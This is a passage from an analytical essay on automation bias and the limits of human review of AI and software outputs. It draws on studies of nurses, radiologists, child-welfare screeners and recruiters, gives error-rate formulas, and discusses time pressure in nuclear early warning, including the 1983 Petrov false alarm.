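| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Other doctors reading ECGs | 86.4% | 27.4% |

For the radiologists, the first column of figures gives their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made little difference in those cases, but it helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time. In the ECG experiment, when doctors saw only one automated diagnosis per recording, the advice they were following was wrong half the time. They may have carried over their trust from the much better software they used at work. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that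 people tend to transfer trust from one AI system to another, which they rarely do with human colleagues.

If expertise protects people from bad advice, losing it will make their checks less effective. Short periods of automation do not seem to cause such a loss. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting decline when people took it over again, but ten minutes is too short to reveal the effects of years of use. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the loss of unused skills as extensively documented in aviation, medicine and other high-stakes work, and add that people who depend on a system from the start may never develop the skills. Skill loss requires only regular use of the system and happens slowly, so a hospital could test its staff in the first month, find that they catch the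 software's errors, and have a much weaker safeguard five years later.

Fear of blame can discourage people from overriding even a system they distrust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools that predict reoffending were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. American doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. A doctor who prescribes against its recommendations may attract attention as an "overprescriber" and could lose her licence.

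These doctors and judges may check carefully, conclude that the system is wrong and follow it anyway. But accountability can also make people less likely to defer to the system, because someone who must justify every decision has a reason to look at the evidence. Earlier research found that accountability reduced automation bias, but in Kupfer's hiring experiment, emphasising people's responsibility did not significantly increase their checking. A likely reason for the difference is that being answerable for making a good decision is not the same as being answerable for disagreeing with the software.

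### What a misleading prediction did to nurses

Experiments that give participants wrong advice often leave it unclear whether they had the information they needed to reject it. Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, avoided this problem by showing participants each patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. In their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. Most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to ten.

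The researchers compared four versions of the display. The first had no AI assistance. The second showed a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care. The third instead had AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the fourth had both the prediction and the annotations. Good performance meant high concern for patients who became emergencies and low concern for the rest.

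*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance here means how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. A loss of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger loss means that participants were more worried about the patients who were safe than about the emergencies. Some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses handled easily without AI.

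According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the explanatory data beside a wrong prediction did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect "swept everything else away". Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect on performance, so they too could mislead.

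The researchers' further analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was right, and they concluded that the AI had changed how people thought about the patient. They do not think that participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI. The ratings do not show which readings each person studied, so it is hard to rule out that some participants looked at little besides the red bar. If the researchers are right, however, people can go on checking and still be a poor safeguard, because the prediction affects how they interpret the evidence they check it against.

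This failure differs from the one in premise 2. Participants saw only ten cases, too few for a long run of correct predictions to make them complacent, and the experiment did not test whether those who believed the AI was more reliable did worse. It suggests that a person's check on an AI can fail from the first day of use. The experiment is a limited guide to hospital practice because only 12 participants were licensed nurses and no real patient depended on the answers. The two ranges come from the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the tool would help overall.

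### Evidence overlooked and evidence set aside

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias, which helps to sort these findings. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the system without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, the person looks at the evidence and follows the system anyway. Evidence is accessible if someone trained for the role could recognise the contradiction with effort. If workload makes checking practically impossible, Jovchevski and colleagues do not call the resulting error automation bias.

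The medical students who consulted too little information before prescribing showed weak automation bias. The best evidence for strong automation bias comes from pathology. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the answer in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, though it made the resulting errors larger.

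Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in a game about trusting strangers. Participants saw how another player had behaved in earlier rounds, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled as coming from an AI. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

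Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated whenever people rely on a system more than its performance warrants, however confident they are in themselves. This is their answer to the objection that the pathologists were rational to defer, even if it sometimes turned out badly, because they were unsure of their own estimates and the software had served them well. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The AI rates him as high risk. She knows that its training data contain too few people with such incomes, but she defers to it because it is usually right.

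The loan officer is clearly making a mistake, because she has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. In the pathology results, experts gave up correct answers somewhat more often than they corrected wrong ones (38 against 29). This is worrying, but the difference is small, and the results do not show that the experts had a specific reason to doubt the system. The argument for strong automation bias is therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

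Weak and strong automation bias need different remedies. Someone who has not looked at the evidence may need a lighter workload, a quicker way to check or a warning that the system makes mistakes. These will do little for someone who has already looked at the evidence and set it aside. She needs to know when the system tends to be wrong, and perhaps also that her employer will support her if she disagrees with it. A remedy can miss its target, as the Ohio State annotations did when they drew attention to the data but did not stop the prediction from dominating. Similarly, an organisation that records how often staff open a patient's chart will detect the weak form but not the strong one.

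### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

People who use a system do not always stop checking it. The best real-world evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's child welfare hotline introduced a risk score in August 2016 to help workers decide which calls to investigate. The software used administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the placement score was 18 or more, the case was labeled "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

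The fault made some of the software's inputs wrong, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

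The tool changed which referrals workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but among cases whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also did well when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were about as likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Later decisions by social workers suggest these choices were sound. In the same 11–15 range, more than half of the investigated cases with too-low scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated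 cases.

Workers were less successful at correcting for errors when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so the error still led to many investigations that the correct score would not have required. They showed little sign of correcting inflated scores below the mandatory range. At the top of the scale, the approval rule may have contributed to the problem, since it made investigating easier than declining to. Workers may also have feared leaving a child in danger more than visiting a family unnecessarily.

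Several features of the job probably helped. The workers heard what the caller said, which the software did not. They also had time to open the original administrative records, which still contained the correct data. The tool gave them a score without an explanation or a summary of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a summary might have exposed the fault, but that it might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original records. Workers could also override the score, though they sometimes needed permission. The study looked back at past decisions, so it could not test how much each feature contributed.

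Workers may have made these overrides without noticing the errors, by judging each call on its merits and treating the score as one consideration among several. This is still an effective check, and in some ways a better one, because it does not depend on anyone suspecting a fault. But the case does not strictly refute premise 2, because nobody knows whether the workers thought the score was more reliable than their own judgement. It does refute the stronger claim that any system people use will lose its human check, since workers in Allegheny County let the score influence their decisions while continuing to use their own evidence.

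It is less clear whether this can last. The workers had learned to interpret the county's records before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

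## When checking less is rational, and when it makes results worse

Checking a system takes time from other work, and the more reliable the system is, the less there is to gain from checking it. A child-welfare worker who checked every score against the original records, for example, would have less time for callers. People who check a reliable system less often may therefore be dividing their time well.

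In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised research on complacency, arguing that a missed failure doesn't show that the operator was complacent. Someone who has to watch several instruments can't look at them all at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show complacency, researchers would first have to work out how often she should have looked, and then show that she looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word itself. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor design.

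*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to supply the missing standard. The researchers modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and measured how far people's actual strategies fell short of it. They applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as complacency would predict. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if the automation's long run of good performance was making them complacent.

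In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which seems to contradict the idea that a reliable system needs less checking. The two conclusions may assume different goals for the operator. An operator who must catch every failure within ten seconds has to check about every ten seconds, even if failures are rare. Rarer failures justify fewer checks when she is instead weighing the time and effort of checking against the harm from a missed failure.

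Even if a nurse is right to open the chart less often, as Moray and Inagaki's objection implies she can be, the errors she would have found there still reach the patient. The dilemma requires only that checking falls, whether or not anyone is to blame. The objection makes premise 2 easier to believe, because even a sensible and conscientious person would check a better system less.

### The rule for a single case

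Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to check an output. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that she corrects a wrong output if she checks it, and *L* the loss if a wrong output goes uncorrected. (The earlier calculation about better-than-human systems used *s* for *p* and *c* for *d*.) The expected benefit of checking is *p* × *d* × *L*.

Checking has two costs. One is the time and effort, *k*. The other is the risk that she talks herself out of a correct answer. If *f* is the chance that she overrides a correct output and *M* is the loss when she does, this costs (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* on average. She should check if

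*p* × *d* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*.

Whether checking is worthwhile can differ between two outputs of the same system. In the eCART figures, about 0.64% of the observations without an alert (63 of 9,800) preceded a deterioration. If examining the patient would catch half of these and never lead the nurse to a wrong override, the examination is worthwhile only if its burden is less than about one three-hundredth of the harm from a missed deterioration. An eCART alert has a 76.5% chance of being wrong, which is more than a hundred times higher, although acting on a false alert usually does much less harm than missing a deterioration. A nurse who examines patients after an alert and leaves most of the others to routine rounds may be following the rule.

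But she may not weigh the losses as the hospital would. She does the checking, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error. If she considers only how an error would affect her, she will stop checking too soon. Fear of blame for disagreeing with the software has a similar effect, because it makes her more reluctant to override it. Checking less can therefore be rational for the reviewer but bad for the organisation.

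She also needs to know *p*, and checking is one of the main ways to find out. If she stops checking, she won't notice when a software update makes the system worse. The single-case rule leaves out what she learns from each check about later cases, so she should check somewhat more often than it implies.

### How review changes the total number of errors

Over many cases, two kinds of error remain after a person has reviewed a system's output. The reviewer fails to correct some wrong outputs, and she overrides some correct ones. The combined error rate is

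*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Here *d* and *f* are averages over all cases, including those she accepts without checking. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) does the same accounting for yes-or-no decisions, adding the share of recommendations that people correctly follow to the share they correctly override to get final accuracy. Review therefore improves on the system alone only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. A person who overrode recommendations at random would lower accuracy whenever the system was right more than half the time, because most of her overrides would replace correct answers.

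Two examples with invented numbers show how the formula works. In the first, an organisation replaces a system that is wrong in 10% of cases with one that is wrong in 4%. Staff trust the new system more, and the share of errors they correct falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Uncorrected errors therefore rise slightly, from 10% × 0.3 = 3.0% of cases to 4% × 0.8 = 3.2%, even though the new system is wrong less often.

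Improving the system makes results worse when the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the system's error rate shrinks. In the illustration, the share missed rises from 0.3 to 0.8, a factor of 2.67, while the system's error rate falls by a factor of 2.5. If reviewers had still corrected a quarter of the errors, the error rate after review would have stayed at 3.0%.

Falling scrutiny can cancel a modest improvement in reliability but not a very large one. Even if the staff stop checking, a system that is wrong in fewer than 3% of cases will let through fewer errors than the old system did with its reviewers. The comparison also leaves out wrong overrides, which usually become rarer as people defer more. If these fell from 2% of correct outputs to 0.5%, the total error rate would drop from 4.8% to about 3.7%, and the new system would be better after all.

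In the second illustration, the reviewer intervenes too much. The system is wrong in 2% of cases, and she corrects half of its errors but also overrides 3% of its correct outputs. The uncorrected errors come to 1% of cases and the wrong overrides to 98% × 3% = 2.94%, for a total of 3.94%, almost double the error rate without review. Her review would have raised the error rate even if she had corrected every system error, because the wrong overrides alone exceed 2%.

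Review reduces the number of errors only if *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the system's error rate, *d* is the probability that the reviewer overrides a wrong output, and *f* is the probability that she overrides a correct one. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. If it is wrong in 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely. The required ratio rises with the system's reliability because there are fewer wrong outputs to catch and more correct ones to override by mistake.

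Telling staff to be more sceptical will help in the first illustration but may do harm in the second. It will probably make them override more outputs, both correct and incorrect, and whether that reduces errors depends on how well they can tell which are which. An organisation that knows only how often its staff override the system cannot tell which problem it has.

### Catastrophic and correlated errors

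The combined rate gives every error equal weight. In the second illustration, review prevents one system error in every 100 cases but introduces 2.94 wrong overrides, so it is still worthwhile if a missed error does at least three times as much harm as a wrong override. For example, if the system recommends which patients can go home, a wrong override may keep a patient in hospital for an extra night, while a missed error may lead to a patient's death. Review also takes up the reviewer's time, which counts against it.

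A catastrophic loss justifies checking even when errors are very rare, but only if the check has some chance of working. A larger *L* does not increase *d*. If the reviewer lacks the information to recognise the error, asking her to look harder will not help, and the size of the loss is a reason to find another safeguard. It is also hard to learn from experience that a catastrophic error is rare enough to ignore. After 1,000 independent cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

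Reviewers and systems may also fail on the same cases. Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong in 10% of cases and a system in 4%. If their mistakes were independent, she would be right in 90% of the cases the system got wrong. But if the system fails mainly on difficult cases, she might correct only a quarter of its errors, even if she worked through every case again. Their separate accuracy figures would be the same in both situations, so those figures can't show how many of the system's errors she would catch.

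System errors can also come in clusters, as they did when a fault in Allegheny County corrupted the inputs to many scores. Spot checks are much more useful against clustered errors than against isolated ones. A reviewer who checks one output in 50 will find at most 2% of isolated errors. But if a fault makes all 500 of a day's outputs wrong, she will check ten of them. Even if she has only a 50% chance of noticing the error in each, independently of the others, the chance that she misses it all ten times is about one in a thousand.

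### What happens when people and AI work together

The broadest evidence on these questions comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis covers 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis combines the results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups as a multiple of the standard deviation.

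People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Better when working alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.46 better |
| AI | 0.54 worse |

A person who accepted every recommendation would do as well as the AI alone. So when people who can accept or override an AI's answers do worse than the AI, complacency cannot explain it. They must have overridden more correct answers than wrong ones, as in the second illustration. They may also have missed many of the AI's errors, but that alone would not have made them worse than the AI.

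Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments with the same design but different tasks, each using an AI that was 73% accurate. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They rejected the AI's correct answers more often than they corrected its errors, by four in every 100 cases. People who classified images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Their corrections exceeded their wrong overrides by 17 in every 100 cases, so they corrected at least three in five of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

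The combinations that outperformed both the person and the AI working alone were mostly those in which the AI was worse than the person, but premise 1 implies that people would not use such an AI. The participants had no choice, because the experimenters assigned it to them. An organisation that buys only systems that outperform its staff will tend to end up with the kinds of combination in which human review did worst.

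The results varied widely around these averages, however. About 85% came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and there people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, though the gain could have been due to chance. The baseline, the better partner's score, may also be slightly too high, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good that partner is. The experiments show little about what happens after months of use, when trust has had time to grow.

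A later analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar result for generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

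This replication is useful but not independent. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't measure how the AI did alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and they acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

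In an experiment reported in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers compared the radiologists' judgements with those they would have reached by combining the evidence correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and failed to allow for the overlap between the two, which were based on the same image.

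A radiologist who makes this second mistake overlooks that her errors and the AI's may be correlated. She will be too confident whenever the AI agrees with her, because the same ambiguous shadow may have misled them both. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists overcame these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

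### Recruiters with better and worse AI

None of this evidence directly tests whether a better system makes people check less, as in the first illustration. Testing that requires an experiment that varies the quality of the AI and observes how hard people work. Dell'Acqua did this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so he knew the correct answers.

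He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and the other three had AIs that were right about 75%, about 85% and 100% of the time. The two imperfect systems came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict the test scores. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they were right, and then judged 32 without feedback. They could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate. The website recorded which parts of each application they opened and how long they spent on it.

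Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent more time on the applications, accepted its recommendations less automatically, and made more accurate decisions than those whose AI was 85% accurate. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but with the perfect AI their independence made their results worse, because any departure from its advice was a mistake.

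The findings on effort support premise 2 better than most laboratory work does, because Dell'Acqua randomised the AI's accuracy and recorded what people looked at. The finding that recruiters with the 75% AI were more accurate than those with the 85% AI is harder to interpret. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time. To do better than that, the group with the 75% AI would have had to make at least ten more corrections than wrong overrides in every 100 applications, a margin equal to two-fifths of that AI's errors. Otherwise, the group with the 85% AI must have scored below 85%, which means that its members overrode more correct recommendations than incorrect ones and would have done better to pay even less attention and accept everything.

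Collins (2024) asks in the subtitle of *Human-AI collaboration* whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. He begins with a popular account of Dell'Acqua's experiment from *Co-Intelligence*, where Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI. Dell'Acqua's abstract includes only the comparison with low-quality AI. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show that anyone lost skill by relying on the AI.

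### Why an organisation might choose the less reliable AI

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans gave a theoretical reason for such a choice in 2020. In their model, an organisation decides whether a person or an AI should have the final say. The AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely, but the person can discover useful information about the options if she makes an effort. She will make less effort if she expects the AI to decide anyway. An organisation that wants her effort is therefore more likely to give her the final say, and it may invest less in making the AI reliable or even adopt a biased one.

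Dell'Acqua developed a related model for his recruiters. An AI sends a signal about each applicant, and the recruiter uses it to estimate how likely the applicant is to be qualified. She can examine the application herself, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or go by the AI's signal. She examines it only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves less doubt, so she examines fewer applications and lets through some errors she would otherwise have found.

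The table shows the results of his formulas when half the applicants are qualified and the loss from examining an application is a tenth of the loss from a wrong decision. The recruiter then examines an application herself whenever the chance that the applicant is qualified is between 10% and 90%.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter examines | Wrong final decisions | Total cost per 100 applications, in wrong decisions |
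|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

The recruiter makes more wrong decisions when the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, even though she behaves rationally and knows exactly how accurate it is. Her wrong decisions fall again as the AI approaches perfection. But her total loss, which counts both errors and effort, falls at every step. She makes more mistakes with the 85% AI because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she gives up.

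A firm would therefore prefer the 75% AI to the 85% one only if it cared much more about mistakes than about the employee's effort. That could be true where a mistake harms the firm, or a patient, far more than it harms her, but it is less likely where the firm pays for her time. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticise researchers for asking only whether people and AI do better together, without asking how large the improvement is or what resources it takes. A small improvement may not justify constant monitoring.

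Dell'Acqua also assumes, for simplicity, that a recruiter who examines an application is always right, which makes human effort in the model far more effective than it usually is. With a less capable recruiter, a poor AI would leave more errors than a near-perfect one, although a better AI could still make matters worse within some range of AI quality. The people judging hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time on their own, so more effort from them might not have corrected many of the AI's errors. The nurses and students in the Ohio State experiment had the relevant data in front of them and still followed misleading predictions.

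Whether a worse AI makes people work harder depends on how common the event is. In Dell'Acqua's model, a useless AI leads the recruiter to examine every application only if qualified applicants are neither very rare nor very common. If just 1% were qualified, and effort still counted a tenth as much as a wrong decision, she would reject everyone without looking. Deterioration on a hospital ward is about that rare at any one moment, so a less accurate early warning score would not lead a nurse to examine every patient unless she considered a missed deterioration far worse than a false alarm. In the early monitoring experiments, too, a much less reliable routine did not make people significantly more vigilant.

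Further experiments offer some support for the idea that imperfection keeps people involved. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, reports two studies of recommendation software, each with more than 500 participants. Explanations and user controls could lead people to trust the software too much, and making its recommendations less reliable reduced this effect. In another study, with 119 participants, lower reliability helped people calibrate their trust because they saw several of the system's errors. But better-calibrated trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, since a less reliable system also gives more bad advice.

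Reducing an AI's reliability can also replace overreliance with underreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. An organisation that chose the weaker AI might find that its staff ignored it, as Bainbridge warned, and would still have to accept the additional errors. Before choosing, it would need to test both systems with its own staff and compare the final decisions.

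## How short deadlines remove the time to check

The calculations above assume that a reviewer can check an output whenever she thinks it is worth the effort, but a short deadline may not give her time. A reviewer with twenty seconds per case can thoroughly distrust a system and still be unable to open the file that would show its mistake, so the human check can fail even when premise 2 is false.

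Speed is also one of the main reasons organisations adopt these systems, but every minute spent checking the output reduces the time saved. An organisation that checks thoroughly may find that it has saved no time and stop using the system, while one that keeps the time saved leaves the output unchecked. These are the two outcomes of the original dilemma, and neither depends on how much anyone trusts the system.

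*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of time scarcity in military decision-making. Scarcity is *inherent* when the event sets the deadline, as when a missile may already be in flight. It is *induced* when the organisation sets the pace by expecting people to keep up with the machine. An organisation can relieve induced scarcity by hiring reviewers or accepting fewer decisions a day, but it can't extend a deadline set by the event.

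The distinction is less clear when rivals compete on speed. An army that expects its opponent to decide within seconds will want to do the same, so both sides face a deadline they created together.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

Nuclear early warning is the clearest case in which time is inherently scarce. A missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. In that time, staff have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and inform the country's leaders. If the leaders want to respond before the missile lands, they also have to decide and have their orders carried out. Supporters of using AI to identify launches in sensor data expect it to make fewer errors and leave leaders more time.

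Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would leave more time, for three reasons. High accuracy in tests does not show whether a particular alert is correct. Machine-learning systems can make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by constructing inputs that fool them. The reasons for a system's output are also often hard to see, so finding them takes still more time. Because a false alert could lead to nuclear war, someone has to verify each alert, which may take at least as much time as the AI saved.

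The table illustrates this with invented figures for a missile that takes 28 minutes to arrive. The AI cuts the assessment from ten minutes to three, saving seven, but verifying its output takes nine.

| Minutes spent on | Without AI | AI, not verified | AI, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the launch and passing on the data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assessing the data | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Verifying the AI's output | 0 | 0 | 9 |
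| Carrying out an order | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the leaders' decision | 10 | 17 | 8 |

The leaders gain seven minutes if nobody verifies the alert and lose two if somebody does. An official who compared only the first two columns would think the AI had given the leaders more time.

By contrast, Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could give leaders longer to decide and de-escalate, because it can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. She also acknowledges the danger of false alerts, and notes that developers have very little data from nuclear crises to train a system on.

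Which of them is right depends on how long verification takes. If a different kind of sensor could confirm or contradict the alert in two minutes, the leaders in the example would gain five minutes. This check is quick because nobody has to understand how the AI reached its conclusion. If analysts have to reconstruct the AI's reasoning or go through the raw data again, Amoroso and colleagues are probably right.

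Leaders can also deliberate while the alert is being verified. In the example, they would then have 17 minutes, but for the first nine they would not know whether the alert was real. They could use those nine minutes to call the other government or protect their own communications, but not to make a decision that depended on the result. AI might help more by detecting launch preparations hours or days ahead, when the 30-minute limit does not yet apply.

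### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced such an alert in September 1983. He was the commanding officer on a night shift at a centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, a network of satellites watching American missile fields. A siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The system reported one missile, with "high reliability", and soon afterwards four more. The alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but Petrov had to judge within about ten minutes whether the attack was real. The best-known accounts, including *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) and *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018), draw on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

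He reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later found that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds. According to RFE/RL, a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

Petrov had several reasons for doubt. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the screens showed five. Ground-based radar showed nothing. He also knew the system unusually well because his main job was to improve its software. The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready, and Messmer writes that Petrov knew it was new and relatively untested. Petrov described his decision as partly a guess and spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut".

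Only the last of these reasons concerned the system's reliability. The small number of missiles would have been odd whatever system reported it. The lack of radar detections was also independent evidence, but it was weak in the first minutes because radar could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon. Nobody can say how much each reason influenced him, since the accounts rest largely on what he remembered years later.

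A better record would have weakened his doubt but not necessarily removed it. Suppose an officer in a tense year puts the chance of an attack on any one night at one in 1,000, and the system is certain to detect an attack. If the system gives a false alarm one night in 100, an alarm is ten times as likely to be false as real. If it gives a false alarm only one night in 10,000, an alarm is ten times as likely to be real as false.

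Now suppose that a report of just five missiles is 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. The odds that the alarm is false become 500 to 1 for the first system and 5 to 1 for the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how other evidence can justify doubting even a system with an excellent record. However, an officer who dismissed the second system's alarm would have a one in six chance of dismissing a real attack.

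That calculation also assumes that the officer weighs the other evidence properly. Someone who had watched the system perform perfectly for ten years might not ask why it reported only five missiles, and an officer without Petrov's knowledge of the software might not have wondered whether it was working. Researchers have since based a survey experiment on his situation.

Petrov also had a personal reason to go along with the system. In a press account held by the National Security Archive, he says he is certain that if he had reported an incoming strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". He later received a reprimand over paperwork instead of the reward he says his superiors promised. The doctors and judges described earlier also had more to fear from contradicting the software than from following it.

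His decision probably did not save the world by itself. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on that information. False alarms were relatively common, and Soviet forces had procedures for checking them. Leaders could issue a preliminary command that enabled the system to transmit a launch order, but the decision to fire would come only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

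If Podvig is right, the incident is weaker evidence that one sceptical operator can be the last safeguard. It also shows that the inherent scarcity of time is partly a matter of policy. A missile's flight time is fixed, but it limits how long leaders have to decide only if they intend to respond before impact. A government confident that its forces would survive a first strike can wait, which gives it much more time to find out that an alert was false.

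### When the machine sets the pace

Induced scarcity begins when a system produces recommendations so much faster than people used to that the people who have to approve them become the bottleneck. Their superiors then want them to work faster, and may judge them by how many recommendations they approve.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a day. At 20 seconds each, one person can review them all in 33 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, so they would need seven people working eight-hour shifts. The figures of 100 a day and 20 seconds come from separate press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, cited by Amoroso and colleagues, and are combined here only as an illustration.

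A reviewer who distrusts the system gets no more time than one who trusts it. She can reject whatever she has no time to check, but then the organisation gets little use from the system and will probably replace her or change the rules. Blaming her errors on automation bias would be misleading, and warning her that the system makes mistakes would not help.

If the organisation gives her a full eight-hour day, she can spend just under five minutes on each recommendation or half an hour on 16 of them. Which is better depends on how well she can pick out the doubtful ones. Suppose ten of the 100 are wrong, and that she catches 20% of errors in five minutes and 80% in half an hour. On average, she would catch two errors by spending five minutes on each recommendation, but only 1.3 by spending half an hour on 16 chosen at random. If she can choose 16 of which three in ten are wrong, she would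 catch nearly four. Even then, she would miss more than six of the ten errors, and spending half an hour on all 100 recommendations would take 50 hours.

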